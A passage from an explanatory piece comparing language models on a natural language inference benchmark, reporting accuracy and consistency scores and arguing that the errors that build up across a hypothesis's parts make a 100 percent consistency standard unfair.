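| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 78.9 |
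| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.4 | 74.9 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model, but GPT-4o was more consistent. Consistency was also lower when the model mislabelled the whole pair. For Llama 3 70B, it was 89.5 percent on pairs the model labelled correctly and 46.3 percent on the others. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest using consistency to compare models with similar accuracy.

The last column is evidence about whether a high score requires inference. When each model's own judgements of the parts of a hypothesis decided the label, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2 to 9 points. That shouldn't happen if a model works out its label from what each part claims, so the models probably reach some correct labels in another way.

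But the parts can be harder to judge than the whole. Some are awkward statements that nobody would write in a caption, such as "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree". Small errors also add up, as they do in contrast sets. A model that judges each part correctly 97 percent of the time will get all five parts of a hypothesis right only about 86 percent of the time. A model with consistency in the eighties may therefore still make quite reliable inferences about each part, and people's consistency on the same statements would be a fairer standard than 100 percent.
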